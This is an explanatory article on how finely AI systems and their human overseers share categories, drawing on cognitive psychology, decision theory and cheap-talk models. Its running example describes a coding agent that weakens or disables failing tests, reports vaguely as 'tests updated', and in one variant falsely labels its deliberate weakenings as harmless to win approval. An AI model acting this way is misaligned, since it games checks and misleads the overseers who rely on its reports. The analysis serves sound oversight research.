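# Granularity of shared concepts between AI systems and their human overseers

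## Concepts, categories and levels of detail

The granularity of shared concepts is the level of detail at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the people who supervise it categorize things in the same way. Supervisors sort what the system does into categories, such as safe and unsafe or finished and unfinished, and approve, correct or stop it accordingly. The system also sorts cases, through the labels it assigns and the words it uses to describe its own work. When the two sets of categories differ in detail, supervisors lose some control, because they cannot act on a distinction that the system's descriptions leave out or give an instruction that depends on a distinction the system does not make.

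A coding agent, an AI system that edits a software project on its own, might finish a job and report "tests updated" to a programmer. Tests are small programs that run the project's main code and check its results. The agent may have corrected a wrong expected answer in a test, or it may have weakened a test until it passed, even though the test had caught a real fault in the code. The message is true in both cases, so a reviewer who has only the message cannot tell which happened.

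The reviewer is an *overseer*, a person or group of people who must judge or correct what an AI system does. A *category set* is the set of categories that a person or system sorts cases into. Formal work treats it as a partition, so each case falls into exactly one category. Here are eight invented changes to a project's tests, with four category sets that divide them.

| Change to the tests | Agent's message | What the reviewer needs | Detailed review | Type of edit |
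|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct a wrong expected value | updated | sound | corrected | lines changed |
| 2. Use a function's new name | updated | sound | corrected | lines changed |
| 3. Add a test for empty input | updated | sound | extended | lines added |
| 4. Delete an exact duplicate of a test | updated | sound | tidied | lines removed |
| 5. Raise the permitted error until a wrong result passes | updated | weakened | loosened | lines changed |
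| 6. Replace the right expected value with the program's wrong output | updated | weakened | loosened | lines changed |
| 7. Add an instruction to skip a failing test | updated | weakened | disabled | lines added |
| 8. Delete a failing test of a required feature | updated | weakened | disabled | lines removed |

*Granularity* is how finely a category set divides cases; a finer set separates more of them. The agent's message separates none of the eight. One category set *refines* another if each of its categories lies wholly inside a category of the other. The detailed review's five categories refine the pair "sound" and "weakened" because each lies wholly inside one of those two. A reviewer who hears "loosened" can therefore infer "weakened", but can't tell from "weakened" alone whether the agent loosened a test or disabled it.

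The last column, type of edit, is no use to the reviewer, even though it has three categories and the reviewer's set has only two. Half of the changes in each of its categories are sound and half are weakened, so knowing that the agent removed lines does not help the reviewer decide whether to worry. The type of edit and the reviewer's set are *cross-cutting categories*, meaning that neither set refines the other and each separates cases that the other merges.

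A *shared category* is one that the system and the overseer apply to the same cases, closely enough for the decision at hand. "Tests updated" is a shared category for what the agent touched, since both sides would apply it to all eight rows. The exchange lacks a shared category for weakened tests. The agent may be able to tell which tests were weakened, and so may the reviewer with the code open, but the message has no label for them.

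### Broad, middle and narrow levels

Psychologists have long studied how finely people divide things into categories. They distinguish a category, a set of things that people treat as equivalent, from a concept, the mental representation of that category. In an example from Noba's introductory text *Categories and Concepts*, the trucks in the world are the category and a person's idea of trucks is the concept, which can be wrong.

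Many everyday categories nest inside one another, as terrier does in dog and dog in animal. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues ran the classic experiments on such hierarchies. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) distinguished a superordinate, or broad, level (furniture), a basic, or middle, level (chair) and a subordinate, or narrow, level (kitchen chair). Some familiar categories don't fit this scheme. Rosch and her colleagues excluded "food" from their materials, for example, because it cuts across many other taxonomies.

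In one experiment they showed students colour pictures from a set of 54 objects and asked them to name each one. For some students, the broad name was enough to tell each picture from the others they were shown. A second group needed the middle-level name. A third group saw all 54 pictures, including pairs such as two kinds of chair, and needed the narrow name. These differences had almost no effect on the names students used. Across the three groups, they gave 1,595 middle-level names, 14 narrow ones and one broad one. The group that needed narrow names used them 5 times in 540. In a separate check, other students made no errors in identifying 32 of the 36 narrow categories that were not trees, fish or birds, so ignorance does not explain the result.

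Rosch and colleagues argue that the middle level best balances two pressures. Fine categories let a person predict more about a thing from its name, but every extra distinction takes effort, and many are irrelevant to the purpose at hand. The best balance is at the broadest level where members of a category still have a lot in common. The researchers asked students to list attributes and counted those that at least six of 20 students named. "Furniture" had 3 such attributes, while table, lamp and chair averaged 9 and narrower categories such as kitchen chair averaged 10.3, so most of the gain came between the broad and middle levels.

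They also put the idea in terms of probability. The *cue validity* of an attribute *x* for a category *y* is P(*y* | *x*), the probability that a thing belongs to *y* given that it has *x*. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of these values over the category's attributes, so it can exceed 1. Furniture scores low because its members have few attributes in common. Kitchen chairs also score low, because they share attributes such as a seat and a back with other chairs, which makes those attributes weak evidence that something is a kitchen chair.

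The phrase "tests updated" is analogous to such a default name, because it serves most conversations but fails when the narrow distinction matters. The analogy is limited because Rosch and colleagues made their claims about concrete objects, which have shapes and which people handle in characteristic ways. An edit to a test has neither property. The finding that carries over most safely is that speakers who know a narrow word may still not use it when the listener needs it.

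### Typical members and unclear edges

A partition also leaves out how typical each member of a category is. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. To measure such differences, Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, had 209 students rate members of ten categories from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). She told them that a retriever or a German shepherd is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which they would rather own.

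Rosch and Mervis found that a member is typical of its category when it shares many attributes with the other members and few with other categories. Robins fly, sing and nest in trees, as many birds do. Penguins do none of these things, and they swim with fin-like wings, which makes them more like fish.

Category membership becomes less certain farther from the typical cases. Noba describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people questions such as whether an olive is a fruit, then asked again two weeks later. On borderline items, people changed their answers up to 22% of the time. Treating categories as a partition is therefore a simplification that is useful for reasoning about refinement but least accurate at the edges. Agreement on typical cases is also weak evidence of agreement on the rest. A reviewer and an agent could agree that deleting a test counts as weakening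 it, but disagree about whether raising its permitted error from 1% to 2% does.

### Concepts before values

Most discussion of AI alignment concerns values, that is, whether a system pursues what people want it to pursue. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that before people can even try to align an AI system's values with their own, they and the system must align the concepts they use to understand the world. *Concept alignment* is the degree to which an AI system and people use the same concepts.

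In one of Rane and colleagues' examples, a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child believes the tall glass now holds more because, unlike the adult, the child has no concept of volume. Even if both want a fair division, they will still quarrel over the juice. In another example, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian is explaining the paths of projectiles. They describe such frameworks as cutting across the same conceptual space in different ways. The reviewer's categories and the type of edit in the table above are related in the same way.

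Their machine examples are older failures, such as an image classifier, described in research from 2016, that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. The classifier seemed to share the human concept as long as every wolf in the pictures stood in snow. Rane and colleagues connect this to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Fluent use of a word is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. Rane and colleagues are almost as cautious about evidence from inside a model. A model whose *representations* (the patterns of numbers inside it that stand for inputs) are arranged like human ones may still not use the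 concepts as people do.

An AI system can share its overseers' concepts without sharing their values. The coding agent might distinguish repaired tests from weakened ones exactly as the reviewer does, and weaken tests anyway because its training rewarded passing results. The shared concepts still help the reviewer, because both sides understand the complaint "you weakened this test" the same way.

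The claim that concepts must be aligned before values is open to challenge. *Concept Alignment* is a position paper without experiments of its own, and its examples support a narrower claim. To settle the quarrel over juice, the child needs the concept of volume but not most of the adult's other concepts. Rane and colleagues themselves allow that two people can talk about apples perfectly well even if one thinks of a red, sweet apple and the other of a green, tart one. A more defensible reading is that people can hold a system to a value only if it shares the concepts they use to state that value, as precisely as the case requires. On that reading, work on concepts and work on values can proceed at the same time.

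Rane and colleagues propose measuring how far people share concepts with one another and requiring at least that much sharing from an AI system. They add that the standard of proof must be higher for a machine, because people can assume that other people have similar bodies and experiences. The requirement therefore depends on how much people actually agree, which turns out to be less than most people think.

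### Whose concepts

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged common animals and half judged US politicians. Each person received one target, such as "finch", and saw each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine items in that domain twice. For each pair, they answered a question such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

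People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report an average agreement of 50% between different people, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. Plain pairwise agreement could not be 33%, so the reported figures presumably come from some other calculation and need caution.

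The clustering analysis by Marti and colleagues is better evidence. It groups people whose answers could have come from one underlying concept, after allowing for each person's inconsistency, and it favours few groups over many. With about 90 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Participants expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and their estimates rose only where actual agreement was very high.

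A second experiment used a different task and gave similar counts. One thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and Marti and colleagues found 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers point out that some of that disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful" and not the concept of a seal. They also drew their participants from one country and suspect that a more varied group would differ more.

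The experiments are also limited as evidence about oversight. They show that different concepts lie behind one word, but they provide less evidence about where people draw a category's boundary, which the definition of a shared category depends on. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. Even so, "the human's concepts" is a simplification, and this limits any comparison with a machine, because no model can agree fully with people who disagree with one another. Researchers call the highest score a model could be expected to reach, given that disagreement, the *noise ceiling*.

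Some of the variation comes from expertise, since experts divide their own field more finely than laypeople do. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, and each group served as novices in the other's field. When asked to name pictures as quickly as possible, they used narrow names such as "robin" or "beagle" on 57% of trials in their own field and 21% outside it. Bird experts confirmed that a picture showed a particular kind of bird almost as fast as they confirmed that it showed a bird (635 against 616 milliseconds). With dogs, confirming the particular kind took them 93 milliseconds longer than confirming that the picture showed a dog.

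Bird experts chose the narrow name on 74% of trials in their own field, but dog experts did so on only 40% of trials in theirs. Tanaka and Taylor's explanation is that a birdwatcher's skill is largely telling species apart at a glance, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. The level of detail that comes naturally to an overseer may likewise depend on their job as well as their years of experience.

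Differences of this sort are often manageable. The birdwatcher's "robin" falls within everyone else's "bird", so the expert can always fall back on the coarser word. One participant in a study by Rosch and colleagues, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes of airplanes than the students did and pictured the planes' undersides and engines. He could also take the ordinary person's view and list what all airplanes have in common. Two people whose categories cross-cut have no shared coarser word to fall back on.

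An overseer and an AI system can stand in either relation, which raises three questions. How fine must their shared categories be for a given decision? How can anyone measure whether two sets of categories agree when the people on one side do not fully agree among themselves? And when the two sets differ, what happens to narrow distinctions, such as the one between a repaired test and a weakened one?

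## How fine the shared categories must be for a decision

Shared categories are fine enough for a decision when they separate the cases that call for different actions. A reviewer who would respond to a loosened test and a disabled test in the same way does not need separate words for them. Statisticians and economists have formalized this idea, and have also worked out when people do better with fewer categories than a decision ideally requires, and when a listener cannot get fine categories because the speaker prefers a different decision.

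### The cost of a category set

Suppose an overseer learns only which category a case falls into and must choose one action for the whole category. Let *p*(*s*) be the frequency of case *s*, and let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from taking action *a* in that case. The best the overseer can do is choose, for each category, the action with the smallest expected loss there. The cost of the category set is the total of those smallest losses:

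Cost = sum over categories *C* of [ the minimum over actions *a* of the sum over cases *s* in *C* of *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*) ]

In an invented example, a coding agent makes 100 edits to a project's tests. Ninety are harmless, six weaken a test by mistake and four weaken one deliberately. The overseer can approve an edit, review it or investigate it. A review incurs a loss of 1 and fully repairs a mistake, but it leaves a further loss of 10 if the agent weakened the test deliberately. An investigation incurs a loss of 4 and leaves no further loss.

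| Edit | Number | Loss if approved | Loss if reviewed | Loss if investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Weakened by mistake | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Weakened deliberately | 4 | 50 | 11 | 4 |

If the agent reports all 100 edits as "updated", the overseer has to treat them alike. Approving them all gives a total loss of 6 × 5 + 4 × 50 = 230, reviewing them all gives 100 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 140, and investigating them all gives 100 × 4 = 400. With one label, the overseer does best by reviewing every edit, for a loss of 140.

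With two labels, "harmless" and "weakened", the overseer approves the 90 harmless edits with no loss. For the ten weakened edits, the loss is 230 if the overseer approves them, 10 + 40 = 50 if it reviews them and 40 if it investigates them, so it investigates them. With three labels, the overseer reviews the six mistaken edits for a loss of 6 and investigates the four deliberate ones for a loss of 16, a total of 22. Separating harmless from weakened edits therefore reduces the loss by 100, and separating mistaken from deliberate ones reduces it by another 18.

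The value of that last split depends on what the overseer can do. If nobody has time to investigate, the loss with one label is still 140. With two labels it is now 50, because the overseer reviews all ten weakened edits. With three labels it is also 50, of which 6 comes from the mistaken edits and 44 from the deliberate ones. The third label doesn't reduce the loss here because review is the best available response to both kinds of weakened test.

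### The coarsest sufficient set

A category set is *sufficient* for a decision if the overseer loses nothing by learning the category instead of the exact case. This requires each category to have an action that is best for every case in it. The *coarsest sufficient set* groups together all the cases that share a best action, and no others. If two actions tie as best for some case, there may be more than one such set. Giving the overseer a new action can require another category. The set has three categories when the overseer can investigate and two otherwise.

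An insufficient set of categories may still be tolerable, depending on how much is lost by merging cases. Suppose the single label "weakened" covers *m* mistaken and *d* deliberate edits. Compared with handling each edit correctly, reviewing them all loses 7 on each deliberate edit, and investigating them all loses 3 on each mistaken edit. The overseer chooses the action with the smaller total loss, so the loss from merging is the smaller of 7*d* and 3*m*. In the example, these are 28 and 18, so the loss is 18. The loss can't rise above 3*m* however much damage a missed deliberate edit does, because the overseer can always investigate every edit with that label. Coarse categories do the most harm when no action within the overseer's resources is safe for all the cases they contain.

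Most overseers also make more than one kind of decision. A set of categories that serves several decisions has to distinguish any two cases that at least one of those decisions treats differently. In the earlier table of eight edits, a reviewer who must decide whether to trust an edit needs the categories "sound" and "weakened". A colleague who decides what to back up needs to know whether the agent changed, added or removed lines. Each of these three kinds of edit can be sound or weakened, so a single set that serves both people needs six categories.

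### Why refinement never hurts an ideal decision-maker

Splitting a category cannot raise the loss in the formula above, because the overseer can still take the old action in both parts and incur the same loss. If a different action is better in one part, switching to it there lowers the loss.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied a more general case in which the signal may also be unreliable. He used "experiment" for any procedure whose results have probabilities that depend on the true state of the world, such as labeling a test edit. Experiment A is *more informative* than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person who observes A can achieve every pattern of expected losses that a person who observes B can.

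Checking every possible decision is impractical, so Blackwell compared this definition with another that does not involve decisions. A is *sufficient* for B if someone who has only A's result could imitate B, using a random procedure that does not depend on the true state. In other words, B is A with noise added or detail removed. He proved that if A is sufficient for B, then A is more informative than B, and he proved the converse for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein showed that the two definitions agree for all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

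Refinement, where one set of labels subdivides another, is the simplest case. A reviewer who hears "loosened" can write down the coarser label "weakened" without any random procedure, so the finer label is at least as good for every decision.

When two sets of categories cut across each other, neither is better for every decision. Each separates some cases that the other groups together, and a decision may depend on telling those cases apart. Classifying edits by type does not help a reviewer catch weakened tests, but it works better for the colleague who backs up deleted lines. The number of categories is therefore a poor measure of whether a set is fine enough.

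The result holds for an ideal decision-maker, who knows the frequencies and losses, works out the best action without effort and ignores any label that doesn't help. Human overseers fall short of this ideal. The result also assumes that labels relate to cases in the same way after the overseer begins to act on them, but an AI system that produces the labels may change how it applies them.

### What finer categories cost

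Narrow labels tend to be less reliable. A mistaken edit and a deliberate one can look identical in the code because they differ in how the agent came to make them. Suppose there are six mistaken edits and four deliberate ones, and the person or program assigning the labels gets each kind right only 70% of the time. On average, the label "mistaken" then covers 4.2 mistaken edits and 1.2 deliberate ones, and the label "deliberate" covers 1.8 mistaken edits and 2.8 deliberate ones.

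The overseer's best response is still to review edits labeled "mistaken", which costs 5.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 10 = 17.4, and to investigate those labeled "deliberate", which costs 4.6 × 4 = 18.4. The total is 35.8, so the third label now saves 4.2 compared with the two-label cost of 40. A perfect label would save 18.

An ideal overseer still gains a little from the unreliable label, as Blackwell's result requires. If accuracy falls below about 61%, that overseer stops using the distinction and investigates every weakened edit, at a cost of 40. A real overseer might keep trusting the labels, which would cost 45 if their accuracy were 50%, no better than chance. Overseers who trust the labels too much can therefore do worse with finer categories than with coarse ones.

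Finer categories also take attention. If sorting each of the ten weakened edits into mistaken or deliberate takes effort worth more than 1.8, the total effort outweighs the 18 that even a perfect distinction saves. At 70% accuracy, the limit is 0.42 per edit.

Overseers may also need training, which is worth its cost only if they use the distinction often. Suppose it costs 900 to train a team to tell mistaken edits from deliberate ones. The team recovers that cost after 5,000 edits if its labels are perfect, and after about 21,000 if they are right 70% of the time. Such expertise can take a long time to build, as it did for the dog and bird experts in Tanaka and Taylor's study.

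### Precise words, vague words and shared codes

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model the choice of vocabulary for people who can learn only a limited number of words. They find that efficient technical languages use precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones. In an earlier version (2006), they describe a salesman who meets clients and an engineer who solves their problems. The two agree in advance on a code that divides the possible problems among at most *K* words. The salesman passes on a word, and the engineer must then work out which of the problems under that word the client has, which costs more when the word covers more problems.

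The simplest example has three possible problems and two words. One problem has probability *p*, greater than one third, and the other two are equally likely. If diagnosis costs 1 for each problem that a word covers, the best code gives the most likely problem its own word and shares the other word between the remaining two. The expected cost is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − *p*.

This rule could mislead overseers, because in oversight a distinction's value depends on how much the losses differ as well as on frequency. The engineer in the model always finds the right problem in the end, so a vague word only adds time, and the same amount whatever the problem is. With the test edits, the rare cases cause the largest losses. Suppose 60 of the 90 harmless edits merely rename a function. An overseer with room for two labels who followed frequency alone might use "renamed" and "other". It would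 then be best to review all 40 edits under "other", for a total loss of 40 + 40 = 80, twice the loss with the labels "harmless" and "weakened".

Crémer and colleagues also asked when groups with different work should use the same code. Suppose one engineer serves two salesmen, there are six possible problems, and each of the three people can learn five words. One salesman uses three words, one for each of the pairs {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. The other uses two words, one for {1, 2, 3} and one for {4, 5, 6}. The engineer has to learn all five words, yet each word still covers two or three problems. If all three people used one five-word code, four of the problems could have their own word and only two would have to share.

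Crémer and colleagues prove that, in their model, partly different "dialects" are never the best choice for people who report to the same engineer. They concede that the result is too strong. If people could learn words beyond the model's fixed limit with extra effort, the engineer would learn more words than the salesmen. Each salesman would probably also keep some special words for events he meets much more often than his colleague does.

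Two teams, each with its own salesman and engineer, have three options. They can keep separate codes, which suit each team's own problems but prevent the teams from passing work to each other. They can adopt a common code, which lets them cooperate but describes each team's problems less precisely. A common code becomes more attractive relative to separate codes as imprecision does less harm, as cooperation brings larger gains and as the two teams' problems become more alike. They can also pay a translator, which lets them cooperate while each team keeps a code closer to its own needs. If the translator's pay is low enough, a common code is best when imprecision does little harm, a translator when it does moderate harm, and separate codes when it does severe harm.

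Incompatible codes can be disastrous even when the words are broad. Crémer and colleagues recount how, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. Everyone involved knew the difference between a helicopter and a plane, but the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore did not think they were breaching the order that governed the no-fly zone, and the Air Force pilots did not expect any American helicopters to be there. Investigators also found other misunderstandings, including two acronyms for the zones that the services interpreted differently.

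An organisation that oversees many AI systems has a similar choice. A reviewer who moves between a coding agent and a customer-service agent will find it useful to have common categories, such as whether the agent stayed within its instructions. A specialist who reviews test edits all day has more reason to learn the terms "loosened" and "disabled". The model supports using specialised words where reviewers meet the distinction often. However, Crémer and colleagues deliberately set incentives aside, so their salesman has no reason to mislead the engineer, whereas an AI system may have reason to mislead its reviewer.

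### When the speaker prefers a different decision

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) separates two causes of loss when a person gives instructions to a language model. The person and the system may have different objectives, or the available messages may be unable to express the distinctions the task needs. Adding words can fix a poor vocabulary but not a conflict of objectives.

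In the test-edit example, suppose the agent assigns the three labels itself, and its training rewarded approval so strongly that it reports all four deliberate edits as harmless. An overseer who believes the labels approves 94 edits and reviews six, for a loss of 200 + 6 = 206. That is worse than the loss of 140 with no informative labels. An overseer who expects the false reports reviews all 100 edits, for a loss of 94 + 6 + 40 = 140. The agent still has three labels, but they no longer reduce the overseer's loss.

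When the disagreement is milder, some information can get through. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a *sender* who knows something and a *receiver* who hears a message and then takes an action that matters to both. In an *equilibrium*, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Under their standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium in effect divides the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

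The best-known version has a uniform distribution and quadratic losses. Suppose the quality of a finished job is a number *ω* (omega), equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender knows *ω*, and the receiver chooses a rating *a*. The receiver loses (*a* − *ω*)² and so wants an accurate rating. The sender loses (*a* − *ω* − *b*)² and so wants a rating that is too high by *b*, the *bias*.

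Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium, because a sender with a bias of 0.05 and a job worth 0.60 would report 0.65 if the receiver believed it. Coarse reports can work because the next message up raises the rating too far for most senders to prefer it. A sender on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages.

That condition fixes the size of the intervals. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, which is the average quality there. A sender at the boundary *t* wants *t* + *b*, so *t* + *b* must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the intervals below and above the boundary have lengths *ℓ* and *ℓ*′, the midpoints are *t* − *ℓ*/2 and *t* + *ℓ*′/2, and halfway between them is *t* + (*ℓ*′ − *ℓ*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives *ℓ*′ = *ℓ* + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

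With *N* intervals, the lengths must add up to 1, so the shortest has length (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*. This must be positive, so the largest possible number of messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With a bias of 1/20, three messages are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four are not because 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 = 1.2. The three intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the receiver's ratings are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The messages are vaguest in the direction of the bias, so if the sender is an agent whose reward favours high ratings, "poor" is a fairly precise word and "good" covers more than half of all jobs.

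These three messages reduce the receiver's average squared error from 1/12, its value with no information, to about 0.016. Three equal intervals would reduce it to about 0.009, so the conflict also makes a given number of messages less useful. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, and a bias of 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or above, the sender can convey no information. These are upper limits, since there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says.

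### Where the assumptions may fail for AI systems

The model describes *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't directly lower the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast it with models of "hard" information, in which the facts determine which messages the sender can send. An overseer can often turn a coding agent's report into something closer to hard information by opening the changed files and running the original tests. The cheap-talk assumption fits better when an agent reports why it made an edit, or when there is too much work to check.

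The model also assumes that senders choose messages strategically and that receivers expect this. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders, giving them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. It scored the information in their nearly 40,000 reports from 0 (none) to 1 (full revelation). Across the four positive biases, the average scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, while the most informative equilibria would score 0.18 to 0.53. These averages exclude one model that too often failed to follow the required format.

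The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models did not benefit from this exaggeration because the receiver removed the constant offset. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to pairs of messages and true states. Overseers usually lack such a record of true states, so they would find the same exaggeration harder to correct.

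Lack of ability does not explain all of this behaviour. When the prompt included the equilibrium number of intervals, four reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cannot tell whether the successful models worked out the intervals or recalled a standard formula. More importantly, vagueness would have lowered the sender's own payoff against this receiver, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a model would report to an overseer when being vague would benefit it.

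In several experiments cited by *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), human senders revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. The paper's review of earlier work adds that reputation and repeated interaction can make messages credible. An overseer who works with the same agent for months and sometimes checks its reports is in a different position from the receiver in a one-shot game.

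Training on rewards may produce a different pattern. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the rational sender with a simple reinforcement-learning program, which tries messages and gradually favours those that brought higher rewards. When sender and receiver had the same goal, the simulations with 21 possible states always settled on messages that delivered at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

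Calvano and colleagues proved that no stable outcome exists when the sender is biased, so learning does not settle on Crawford and Sobel's intervals. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, its messages revealed almost everything about the state, but their meanings kept changing as the sender inflated its reports. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game.

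That favourable result depends on a receiver who always knows what the messages currently mean, or at least learns faster than the program. A human overseer may not keep up. If an AI system starts using "mostly complete" for worse work after further training, a reviewer who learned the phrase from an earlier version will overrate that work. Calvano and colleagues studied only a basic learning method that stores a separate value for each combination of state and message, so their results may not carry over to large language models.

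Crawford and Sobel consider one informed sender who reports on a single scale. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that communication on one scale is possible only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large. On several scales, even a strongly biased expert can sometimes make credible comparisons. For example, an agent that inflates every rating might still report honestly that its documentation is better than its tests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) drops the assumption of a single sender and studies a person who can ask several AI systems the same question, or ask one system to criticise another's answer.

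In the model in Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, a sender who must spend resources to gather information passes on everything they have gathered. In that setting, the overseer's categories may be coarse because the agent never looked for the finer distinction. Asking for more detailed reports would not help unless the agent also had a reason to investigate further.

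Clear communication does not guarantee that the decision-maker keeps control. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies an expert advising a decision-maker when there are many possible actions and much that the decision-maker does not know. In one equilibrium, the outcome is efficient but is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. By contrast, the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting are inefficient and favour the decision-maker. An overseer who relies on an AI system to suggest actions in a complicated software project could receive a clear recommendation and still not know enough to recognise that another option would have suited them better.

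## How an AI system misreads people who use coarser categories

AI systems learn from their overseers by observing their actions or collecting their ratings. This can go wrong when the system draws a distinction that the overseer doesn't. Suppose a reviewer approves an edit that disables a test. The reviewer may not mind disabled tests, or may have read only "tests updated" and not known that one was disabled. A system that treats every approval as informed will learn that disabling tests is acceptable.

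### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A *reward function* gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function and the system looks for behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is useful when the reward function is hard to write down, as with scrambling an egg. The inferred reward function can also guide a system in situations the demonstrations did not include. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

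Inferring people's preferences from their actions requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people plan well, apart from some random error, using the true model of the world. A traveller who has never heard of a shortcut breaks this assumption, so a system that knows every street mistakes the traveller's ignorance of the shortcut for dislike.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) studies this kind of error. In its example, Alice wants a coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Alice assumes that all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

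A person's *construal* of a problem is the simplified model they plan with. Alice's construal has one category, "building", while the observer has two, "locked building" and "unlocked building". Rane and colleagues build on earlier work that explains such simplifications as a sensible use of limited attention.

### Inferring the construal as well

Let *R* be a possible reward function, *ζ* (zeta) the path the person took and *T* the true model, which gives the probability of each result of each action. Standard inverse reinforcement learning applies Bayes' rule:

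P(*R* | *ζ*) is proportional to P(*ζ* | *R*, *T*) × P(*R*)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with reward function *R*, planning with *T*, would take that path. It is the product of the probabilities of each step. Rane and colleagues replace the true model with an unknown construal, *T̃*, and infer both unknowns together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) is proportional to P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*)

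Adding up the results over all the construals then gives the probability of each reward function.

Three invented walks show the difference. On the first, Alice can reach both the bakery and the restaurant by street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. The example assumes that people who think they can reach both places choose their favourite 90% of the time, and that people who think they can reach only one always go to that one.

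| Explanation | Walk 1: bakery | Walk 2: restaurant | Walk 3: restaurant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bakery, knows about unlocked buildings | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers restaurant, knows about unlocked buildings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers bakery, thinks all buildings are locked | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers restaurant, thinks all buildings are locked | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

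Standard inference uses only the first two rows. If both preferences are equally likely at the start, the probability that Alice prefers the restaurant is 0.081/0.090, or 90%. Joint inference uses all four rows. If all four are equally likely at the start, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.909/1.09, or 83%.

The first walk is essential because only that walk shows Alice's preference regardless of what she knows about the buildings. Without it, joint inference would assign the bakery a probability of only 36%. Modelling the construal stops the system from being confidently wrong, but the system still needs to observe the person in a situation where the missing distinction makes no difference.

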